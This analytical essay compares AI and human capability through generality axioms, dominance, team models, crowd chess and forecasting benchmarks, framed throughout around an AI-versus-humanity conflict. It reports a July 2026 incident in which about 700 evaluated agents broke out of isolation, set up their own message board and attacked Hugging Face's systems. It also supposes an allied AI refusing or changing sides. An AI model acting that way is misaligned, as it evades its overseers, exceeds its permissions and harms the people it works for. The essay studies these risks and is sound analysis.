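- transfer, meaning that experience with some tasks improves its performance on others
- compositionality, meaning that it can handle a combination of two tasks if it can do each of them
- robustness, meaning that small changes to a task rarely hurt it much

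The other four concern autonomy, tool use, accurate confidence in its own success and respect for constraints.

This is a reasonable list, and Majumdar is right that a claim of generality needs a set of tasks behind it, but his theorems prove less than he claims. To show that generality is relative, he compares a test made up only of a task the agent does well with a test made up only of a task it does badly. The agent passes the first and fails the second. This is true of any agent with a weakness, so it doesn't show whether generality is relative across realistic mixes of tasks.

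He also says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can cost an agent its AGI status, but the theorem requires a change larger than the failure rate the breadth axiom allows. If the axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks, an agent that succeeds on everything in the original mix still passes after the examiner replaces 3% of it with tasks the agent can't do. Only an agent already close to the 5% limit could lose its status through a very small change.

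Another theorem is that an agent's lowest average score over all possible mixes of tasks equals its score on its worst task. This is correct, because the least favourable mix consists of that task alone. An agent that scores 0.95 on its worst task therefore averages at least 0.95 under every mix. So AGI can be defined as scoring above some fixed level under every mix, which requires scoring above that level on every task, although Majumdar concludes that it can't be defined this way. Whether any agent can meet that definition depends on the tasks.

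Majumdar's robustness theorem contains a mistake. He claims that the robustness axiom fails if a change to the tasks hurts the agent on any nonzero share of them. His proof relies on 1 being no greater than 1 minus the tolerated failure rate, which is true only when that rate is zero. If the tolerated rate is 5% and the change hurts the agent on 1% of tasks, the axiom holds.

Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can correctly certify which agents are AGI. He derives this from Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, and its proof depends on them. Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget of time and memory, and he doesn't show that the theorem still applies to them. With a finite list of tasks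 and a deterministic agent, an examiner could run the agent on each task until the budget ran out and check the results. Even if the claim were true, it would only rule out a method that works for every agent, and someone could still establish that one particular AI qualified.

### Many dimensions and no natural weights

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, makes a simpler, non-mathematical objection to a single scale in an essay attacking what he calls the myth of a superhuman AI (Kelly, 2017). He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a horse and a gorilla. He says nobody can, because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking and each animal has its own mixture. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

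In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that people look general only to themselves, because we cannot see what we can't do. For example, Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is good at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer easily beats him. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace general intelligence as its goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and could also do tasks that we can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

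Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the claim that human intelligence isn't general confuses general with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have too little of these to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right about actual people, but the dispute doesn't matter much for the gap between humanity and an AI, because even if neither is general, one can still be better than the other at everything that matters between them.

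Their definition of the new target describes an AI of this kind. It also relies on the word "important", and deciding which tasks are important is a way of choosing weights, since a task nobody thinks important gets a weight of zero.

Kelly also doubts that one system could be best at everything, as do Goldfeder and colleagues. Kelly cites an engineering rule that nothing can be optimal in every dimension. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no learning method works best on every problem. They add that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each.

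Legg and Hutter had already answered the objection based on the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem averages over all problems equally, but their measure doesn't weight environments equally. The point about energy also assumes that a system has to divide its effort evenly. More importantly, a trade-off limits what one system can do with given resources, and an AI might have far more resources than its opponents. It could lose to a specialist program at every task and still beat people at all of them. Kelly may be right that no one entity will do everything better than we do, but that is a forecast about engineering and doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

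*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the blogger at all of them, so we can tell who is the better player without deciding how much each skill counts. This relationship is called dominance, which means being at least as good in every relevant dimension and better in at least one.

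### Three domains

Suppose that software, persuasion and physical production are the three domains that matter, and that humanity and an AI are scored from 0 to 10 in each. Humanity scores (6, 6, 8). The AI scores (9, 9, 2), because it writes excellent code and argues well but has few factories.

With equal weights, each side totals 20 points and averages 6.67. The AI leads by 3 points each in software and persuasion and trails by 6 in production, so if production gets a weight of *w*, the AI's overall lead is 3(1 − *w*) − 6*w*, or 3 − 9*w*. The two sides tie only when *w* is one third. At 30% the AI is ahead by 0.3, and at 40% humanity is ahead by 0.6. Two people who agreed on every score could therefore disagree about who was ahead because one of them considered production slightly more important.

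If the AI improves to (9, 9, 9), it dominates. It leads by 1 point in production, and its overall lead is 3 − 2*w*, which is positive for every possible weight.

| Weight on production | Lead of an AI at (9, 9, 2) | Lead of an AI at (9, 9, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| 30% | +0.3 | +2.4 |
| 40% | −0.6 | +2.2 |
| 100% | −6.0 | +1.0 |

Kelly is therefore wrong that "smarter than humans" must be meaningless, because in this case it has a clear meaning and is true. But the lead could be anything from 1 to 3 points depending on the weights, so dominance shows that the AI is ahead without showing by how much.

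Even the range from 1 to 3 assumes that the points measure real distances. If the scores only rank the two sides in each domain, we could relabel the AI's 9 in production as 90 without changing any ranking, and its largest possible lead would become 82 points. Dominance depends only on the rankings, so this kind of relabelling doesn't affect it.

Partial agreement about weights can also be enough to show which side is ahead. If everyone accepts that production should get between 10% and 30% of the weight, the AI at (9, 9, 2) leads by between 0.3 and 2.1 points, although it doesn't lead on every ability. The choice of weights would also matter less if abilities tended to rise and fall together, as the general factor in people's test scores suggests they do in humans.

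Dominance depends on the list of domains, though. A reader who commented on Princeton CITP's post asked whether we know the components of intelligence as well as we know those of playing centre field. We don't, and dividing the domains differently can change whether the AI dominates. Suppose we split production into making things and repairing them, and the AI scores 10 and 8 while humanity scores 7 and 9. The averages are still 9 and 8, but the AI no longer dominates because humanity is better at repairing.

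Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment gives full reward for one action and nothing for the other. A claim of dominance therefore has to rest on a limited list of domains, and whoever makes the claim has to defend that list. This is much easier than defending exact weights, because a critic has to name an important domain in which humanity is ahead.

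### From a lead in every domain to a chance of winning

Dominance isn't enough to calculate the probability that the AI would win a conflict. The scores describe capability, but the result also depends on resources, and the AI might start with very few.

If we added resources and position to the list, a side that led in every dimension would be the natural favourite, provided that an advantage in one of them never hurt its chances. But we couldn't tell how likely it was to win, because points for software or persuasion, unlike chess ratings, have never been fitted to the results of any contest. A lead of 3 points could correspond to a 55% chance of winning or a 99% chance.

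The argument about catastrophe depends on an agent's probability of winning a conflict with humanity. The Legg-Hutter formula can include such a conflict as an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses. V is then the agent's probability of winning, with the starting resources and the human response built into the environment. But the environment is so complex that it has a tiny weight in the sum, so an agent could have one of the highest scores on the scale and still lose that conflict every time.

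## What counts as the capability of humanity

The three-domain example gave humanity scores of (6, 6, 8), but there are several ways to count humanity's capability, and each gives a different gap. A forklift truck with a two-tonne capacity can lift perhaps forty times as much as a typical person and about four times the record deadlift of roughly half a tonne. Twenty strong people lifting together could match it. Humanity as a whole can lift far more, because people have built cranes that lift over 10,000 tonnes.

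An AI's lead could likewise depend on whether we compare the AI with the median person, the best expert, the best possible team, or all of civilisation with its tools. Thinking ability is also harder to add up across people than lifting strength. Twenty people can lift about twenty times as much as one, but we wouldn't expect them to be twenty times as clever.

### Which humans a superintelligence has to beat

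The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way people are smarter than chimpanzees.

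A mind that thinks like an ordinary engineer but a thousand times faster would do a thousand years of one engineer's thinking in a year. A thousand ordinary engineers could keep up with it if the work split into a thousand independent pieces, but not if each step depended on the one before. For collective superintelligence, the natural comparison is with existing organisations. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to this form, but Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups.

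In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind define superintelligence by comparison with groups of people. They use "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as the median person, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. They measure a collective by the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, with members from anywhere in the human population. That result may come from the group's best individual or from a team of the best size, so when more people would hinder the work, the AI is compared with the single best expert. They also count the AI as a collective, since one ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. An AI that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks without surpassing them would fall between their AGI and their ASI, although they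 grant that it would arguably be a superintelligence too.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to turn the comparison with groups into a measurement. (The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they can use.) On his scale, a superintelligence has to beat "expert ensembles" in every family of tasks by a standardised margin:

margin = (AI's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference

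The standard error measures how much the difference could vary by chance, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the AI's lead varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.1/√400, or 0.005, so an AI that averages 0.71 against the experts' 0.70 has a margin of 2 and passes. With nine tasks, the standard error is 0.033, so an AI that averages 0.76 has a margin of 1.8 and fails, although its lead is six times as large. The margin measures how sure we can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is, so with enough tasks any real lead passes, however small.

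Chojecki also allows an AI to be compared with "best-in-class automated baselines" in place of human experts. However large its lead over people, an AI could then miss the top level only because another company had built one nearly as good.

### The moving human baseline

Any comparison between an AI and humanity has to specify what resources people may use. Genewein and colleagues point out that better technology and education make people more capable, so any standard based on human performance changes over time. At the extreme, people could match an ASI at every task by building an ASI and giving it the task. If that were allowed, no AI could count as superhuman.

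They avoid this problem by fixing the technology the human group can use. They describe an ASI as a system that would at least reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture available in 2010. It would also finish sooner, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. Against 20,000 experts, the ASI would have to do better in one year than the group did in 200,000 person-years. The group is about the size of a research field or a large corporation, and they consider it too small to build an ASI first.

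Under this rule, the experts get search engines, supercomputers and chess programs that already played better than any person, but no modern language models. Because the date is fixed, an AI doesn't lose its status when people get better tools. But the fixed date makes the test less relevant to a conflict, because people would fight with the tools they had at the time. An AI well ahead of the experts of 2010 could still be behind those of its own day.

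Nobody could run the test as described, and the historical record is only a rough substitute. Some research fields employed thousands of people between 2010 and 2020, but their tools improved over the decade and they rarely concentrated on one problem.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no date. Under it, a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They think this sets a higher bar, potentially much higher if people can use AI to greatly extend their own abilities. They reject it partly because the name is misleading. Even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to get the AI to produce results that people find worthwhile.

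The definition has a further problem for questions about conflict. Suppose an AI scores 90 on a benchmark alone and 95 with human help, while people without it score 40. The AI fails the obsolescence test because people can still improve its work, yet it leads unaided people by 50 points. The obsolescence test measures what people could add to the AI, which is weak evidence of what they could do against it.

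### Teams as mixtures of skills

The definitions above assume that a group can do better than its members. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how that happens. Alex Imas and Andrew Koh are economists, and Shane Legg co-authored the Legg-Hutter measure. They want to know when AI will transform the economy, so the teams in their model are firms.

In their main example, each worker has a capability profile of three numbers, for coding, writing and coordination. A coder has 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has 1 and 9. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

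competence = 2 / (1/average coding + 1/average writing)

The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of the two numbers, so it suits a job in which one bad part spoils the whole, as when a program has excellent code but unreadable instructions. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. The pair's average scores are (5, 5), so their competence together is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain mosaic intelligence.

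An AI at (4, 4) has a competence of 4, so it beats the coder and the writer individually but loses to the pair.

| Human side | Average coding and writing | Competence | Lead of an AI at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | (9, 1) | 1.8 | +2.2 |
| One coder and four writers | (2.6, 7.4) | 3.85 | +0.15 |
| One coder and three writers | (3, 7) | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| One coder and one writer | (5, 5) | 5 | −1 |

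The mix matters more than the headcount. A coder with three writers narrowly beats the AI, and hiring a fourth writer makes them lose.

A group's capability envelope is the set of all averages it can reach by mixing its members. Imas and colleagues call an AI superintelligent if it beats every mixture in the human envelope in every capability. Since an average never exceeds the best member, the AI has to be better than the best coder at coding, the best writer at writing and the best coordinator at coordinating.

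An AI can beat every human team without being superintelligent in this sense. An AI at (6, 6) would code worse than the coder and write worse than the writer, but its competence would be 6, and no mixture of coders and writers gets above 5.

The size of the lead depends on how the model combines skills. If we replaced the harmonic mean with the ordinary average of coding and writing, the coder, the writer and the pair would each score 5, more than the AI. Imas and colleagues also describe a version in which workers divide their time between tasks in the best way. The coder then only codes and the writer only writes, so together they produce 9 units of each skill, or 4.5 per person. The AI has to split its time between the two tasks and produces 2 units of each. With the same abilities, the pair is 25% ahead of the AI under the original rule and 125% ahead under this one.

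### Coordination

The third number in each profile, coordination, determines how well a firm copes with growth. In a firm of *m* workers with average coordination *c*,

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last factor is the loss from having more colleagues to keep up with, which grows with the firm as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. Coders and writers have a coordination *c* of 0.75, so their best firm size is six, and a balanced team of six produces 13.8 per worker. Twelve of them produce about 165 in two firms of six, but about 159 in one firm of twelve.

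Good coordination can make up for low competence. If the AI at (4, 4) also has a coordination of 0.75, a firm of six copies produces 11.0 per copy, well below the human team. If its coordination is 0.9, the best firm size is about 17 copies, and each produces 15.6. The copies are no more competent than before, but their firm now outperforms any human firm in the example. Imas and colleagues simulated this change with people and copies costing the same, and human-only firms disappeared once the AI's coordination reached about 0.85.

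When coordination is above 1, output per worker keeps growing with the size of the firm. Imas and colleagues suggest that AI might reach this level because copies of a model can pass their complete working state to each other, while people lose information when they summarise their work for colleagues and have their own careers to consider.

So anyone who counts humanity as a team should count the AI as a team too, and there is little evidence about how good either team is. The example's coordination scores for people are assumptions. For current AI agents, Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents would multiply output by 1.4 to 1.6. They add that the estimate probably understates the value of AI teams because it ignores the benefit of finishing sooner.

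They also cite an incident from July 2026, in which about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had set up their own message board. Imas and colleagues treat the incident as a breakdown, since the agents shared false beliefs about how the evaluation worked and neglected their assigned tasks. For someone worried about a conflict, it is more alarming, because hundreds of agents organised an attack that nobody had authorised.

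### What the model leaves out of a conflict

Imas and colleagues stress that their results are not forecasts. They designed their model for firms that compete for customers, and in it a firm can undercut its rival but can't sabotage it. In a conflict, a team of specialists would be fragile because the opponent could target the members who are hardest to replace. If the AI put the writer out of action, the competence of the human pair would fall from 5 to 1.8. An AI team of identical copies has no irreplaceable member, but all the copies share the same flaws.

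The model also lets firms rent as many AI copies as they like at a fixed price. An AI at war with humanity would need computers owned by people, who could cut off its power or refuse to rent to it.

Losing is also much milder in a market. In the example, human specialists keep their jobs even when the AI has just become superintelligent, because running a copy costs money and it still pays to hire people for some of the work. This gives the stronger side a reason to trade with the weaker one, but not if it would gain more by taking the weaker side's resources.

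### Whether more people make a smarter mind

Yudkowsky has long argued that adding people to a group does not produce a smarter mind. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, where he wrote much of the AI material, applies this view to companies. On cognitive tasks that many people can work on in parallel, a corporation is superhuman compared with one person. On other tasks, its ability ranges from below human to that of a very good human. For example, a company with 100,000 employees can read a million pages of contracts in a day, but it can't play chess much better than its best player. In 1999, Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

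The model in *Organizing Intelligence* is more consistent with this than it seems. A team's skill in the model is an average, so no team codes better than its best coder, and the pair beats the AI only because the job requires two skills. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view. According to its preliminary survey, groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence in head-to-head contests. But a group's typical member is easier to beat than its best member.

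The dispute is therefore mainly about which tasks would decide a conflict. An organisation is far better than any individual at designing a fighter aircraft or running a national power grid, because such work requires many skills and can be divided into many jobs. Having an idea that nobody else would have can't be divided in this way.

More people can still help find ideas, as long as each person has some chance of success and others can recognise the right answer. If each person independently had a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, a group of ten thousand would have about a 1% chance, and a group of ten million would almost certainly solve it. But if nobody had any chance, adding people would make no difference. Yudkowsky's view matters most if a superhuman AI could confront humanity with problems that nobody can solve, as people can do to chimpanzees. That may be possible,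 but nobody has shown how many of the problems that decide a conflict would be unsolvable for humans.

### Power that comes from tools

Counting people and the way they organise themselves still leaves out their tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters about AI is power, and that comparing intelligence misses the point. They think tools are the main source of human power. People today differ little in biology from those who lived before farming, yet their knowledge and technology let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor say, we are already "superintelligent" compared with our distant ancestors. They think that talk of superintelligence confuses capability with power.

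Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, the main disagreement is over whether more capable systems necessarily become more powerful. People who fear superintelligence tend to think so, while Narayanan and Kapoor believe that institutions, incentives and regulation can prevent it.

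The comparison with our ancestors shows that ability doesn't turn into power quickly. People had modern brains for at least 100,000 years before they had much technology. But chimpanzees have had just as long and have developed only simple tools, so ability does matter for what a species can eventually build. An AI wouldn't need to repeat this long history, because it could learn to use the tools we have already invented. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on whether an AI could get access to those tools.

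*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects to treating AI as merely a new tool. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection about tools matters for deciding whether an AI counts toward humanity's capability, because an AI agent, unlike a hammer, adds to its owner's power only while it does what its owner wants.

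Narayanan and Kapoor also say that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI. If the people are using the same AI, this is nearly true by definition, because they can always let it decide and do as well as it would alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, people can hardly improve on the AI's decisions. But if an AI were fighting us, we would not have its help.

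They consider chess unusual and expect few real-world tasks in which human limitations are so severe that AI can far outperform people. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They may be right about elections, which depend heavily on chance, but wrong about designing weapons. Their argument doesn't make the capability gap meaningless, but we have to say which tools each side has before asking how large the gap is.

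### People equipped with other AIs

Other AI systems are the hardest tools to include in or exclude from humanity's capability. Imas and colleagues allow a capability envelope to include AI models as well as people. Genewein and colleagues exclude modern AI through the 2010 cutoff. Lee would include it, because he expects people facing a hostile AI to have the second-best AI advising them.

Suppose that the hostile AI scores 8 in both coding and writing, and that people have their own AI that scores 7 in both. Without their AI, the human side can reach a competence of at most 5, which is 3 points behind. With it, the human side reaches 7 and trails by 1. Adding human coders and writers to a team of copies of this AI would lower the team's average, so in this model people contribute only the decision about what to do. The capability of humanity is then the capability of the best AI that works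 for it.

Whether an AI belongs on the human side depends on whose instructions it would follow during the conflict. A chess engine counts as its user's tool because it has no interest in who wins. An AI agent might refuse to help, change sides, or have a weakness that the hostile AI knows how to exploit, which is more likely if the same company trained both. If the human side's AI has a 70% chance of staying useful, there is a 70% chance that the gap is 1 point and a 30% chance that it is at least 3 points, and an average would describe neither case.

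A prediction of who would win should count as human capability everything people could actually direct at the time, including AIs that would still follow their instructions. The same rule applies to the hostile AI, so any people it had hired or deceived would count on its side.

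## Experiments that set AI systems or single experts against groups of people

No experiment can include everything that people could direct in a conflict. Researchers instead pick certain people, combine their answers by some rule, and compare the result with an AI's or an expert's. Changing the people or the rule changes the measured gap, sometimes enough to reverse which side is ahead.

### One champion against the World

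Chess games between a champion and a large crowd show what a group gains from its size, although no AI was a player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The crowd, called the World Team, chose each of its moves by plurality vote. Four teenage players advised the voters, who argued about the position on a bulletin board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

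Much of the World's strength came through one of its advisers, Irina Krush, who was 15. She maintained a tree of analysis that incorporated everyone's suggestions and refutations, and much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

Databases that solve endgames exactly later proved that the World could have drawn from the position after move 50. On move 54, three of the four advisers recommended moves that kept the draw. Krush recommended a pawn sacrifice that lost, and the voters chose it. If the four advisers had decided by majority vote, the World would have kept the draw at that point. This doesn't show that the advisers would choose better than the voters in general. On move 26, the other three advisers all opposed Krush's idea, the voters narrowly backed her, and later analysis found her move at least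 as good as theirs.

Magnus Carlsen did worse than Kasparov, drawing against a World team of 143,000 players in 2025 after 32 moves and six weeks (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The Week in Chess counts 33 moves (*Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, 2025). The back-row pieces started in a random arrangement, which makes memorised openings useless, and each side had 24 hours per move. Chess.com, the host, had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin, according to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw* (2025).

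The World cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move, so about one player in nine voted on a typical turn. On move five, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and it came 700 votes behind the winner. If about 350 people had switched to it, the World would probably have lost, and the game would be cited as evidence that crowds are weak. Five coaches advised the voters, and one of them, Dane Mattson, says the discussion became more organised as the game went on.

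In earlier games, Anatoly Karpov beat an internet crowd in 1996, and Paul mentions three more in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and Carlsen drew with one crowd in 2002, aged 11, and beat another in 2014. Over the six games, the single player scored five points, which is a lead of 280 points under Elo's formula. If the champion were as strong as Carlsen at his peak, the crowd would be rated near 2600, the level of a good grandmaster, far above the typical voter and well below the best human. Six games against different crowds can't support a real rating, but the result fits Yudkowsky's view that a large group plays chess little better than its best player.

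Chess engines make these games harder to interpret. Members of the 1999 team relied heavily on engines, although these gave worthless advice in the final endgame. By 2025 anyone with a phone could consult a program that would beat Carlsen, so that year's game tested a human crowd only to the extent that its members didn't use one.

### Forecasting against a median

The main tests of AI forecasting compare a system with the combined forecast of a group of people. *ForecastBench* (2024) collected forecasts from 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Each member of the public answered 20 random questions from the benchmark, while the superforecasters answered at least 20. The paper used each group's median forecast for each question.

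They scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast for an event that occurs scores 0.04, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The median of a group's forecasts tends to score better than its members do on average. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64, which average 0.27, while their median of 60% scores 0.16. The first forecaster scored better than the median, but someone else will usually be best on the next question, and using the median doesn't require knowing who.

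When the benchmark began, the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every AI. A year later it ranked 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The best model that year, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better. The square roots of these scores show that the model's probabilities were typically off by about 32 percentage points and the superforecasters' by about 28. So by late 2025 AI was ahead of humanity if "humanity" meant the median of the public, but behind if it meant the median of the superforecasters.

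The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, next measured a gap of 0.017 between AI systems and superforecasters. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated this with about one year of AI progress and extrapolated parity in November 2026. Parity seems to have come sooner. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the top system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a difference like the observed one about 41% of the time. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecaster median.

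The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the newest systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common. It adjusts for how hard each set of questions was, which links the two groups indirectly, just as old chess engines link modern engines to humans. The institute says this extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

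Critics disagree about which way the comparison is unfair. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report set one model against a crowd, and proposed comparing one with one or a crowd with a crowd. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which already combines several models. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the opposite complaint. According to its *Not So Fast*, the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, and randomised trials have found that teams beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point is fair, because the median of 39 people who never met combines only what they already knew separately, while a team can also discover that a member has made a mistake.

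### The market as the human side

The price on a prediction market could also represent humanity, since it combines the views of everyone who bets and changes as they learn more. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared this price with the forecasters on ForecastBench, who see it when they answer a market question. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse than the price. None had beaten it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating it.

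By this measure no forecaster beats humanity, but a system can match it by copying the market price. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Such a system has hardly any forecasting ability of its own on those questions. It relies on the bettors' ability, which it would lose in a conflict if they stopped trading or kept their prices secret.

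Some AI systems seem to do better than copying the market's forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had made 6% on $100,000 since June by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. It also reports that a developer at a rival, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many other people's bots lost money.

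### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by paying professionals to answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In its tournament of early 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The organisers picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer. They then combined the forecasts within each group, using medians for yes-or-no questions and averages for numerical ones.

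The score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the Pros', so a score of −20 means that the Pros' probability was typically about 22% higher. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, a difference of about 1% between the teams' probabilities in spring, with a confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the score. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the following season. Neither 2026 result is statistically distinguishable from zero, and both count against Good Judgment's remark that the Pros had won every Metaculus competition "by a large margin".

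The same data gives quite different gaps when counted in other ways.

| Comparison | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Pros against the ten best bots, as teams | Pros ahead by 1.25 | Pros ahead by 0.26 |
| Ten Pros against all bots, as teams | Pros clearly ahead | Pros ahead by 12.08 |
| Places in the top ten, ranked individually | Pros take 9 | Pros take 6 |

In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, although the two teams were almost level. Metaculus warns that luck has more influence on individual rankings, but the contrast suggests that combining bots helps more than combining Pros. The best bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.5 points, and combining between two and ten bots cut the gap to about 2. Adding weaker bots then made the team worse. In Imas and colleagues' model of complementary skills, a firm's mix of workers likewise matters more than their number.

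The result also depends on how the forecasts are summarized. In spring the Pros gave the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won, so the averages were nearly equal. Which measure is relevant depends on whether a conflict would consist of many small decisions or a few that matter a great deal.

### The cup that an AI won

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the bots of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

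*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the competition's standings on 20 August, when one bot was ahead of every human. By the end, two bots were. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

In the same summer, the best AI beat every human in the cup, but a team of ten Pros was level with or slightly ahead of a team of ten bots. These results are compatible because the cup's entrants are volunteers and not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, while Metaculus chose its Pros for their records.

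AI would be far ahead of human superforecasters if both had the same budget. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Someone who needed a thousand predictions by tomorrow could not use superforecasters, however accurate they are.

Questions in these competitions are also easier to score than those that arise in a conflict. The cup covers about four months. A military planner would ask what the enemy will do if she cuts its power supply, and nobody can score that forecast unless the power is cut. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AIs now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but reports that the experts consulted for it thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions.

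### Puzzles that somebody can solve

The measured gap between an AI and humans depends on whether the AI is compared with the average person or with a group's combined results. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) presents visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. More than 400 members of the public tried the puzzles. The average score was about 60%, but every task was solved by at least two testers. An AI that scored 80% would be about 20 points above the average person but 20 points below the testers' combined score of 100%.

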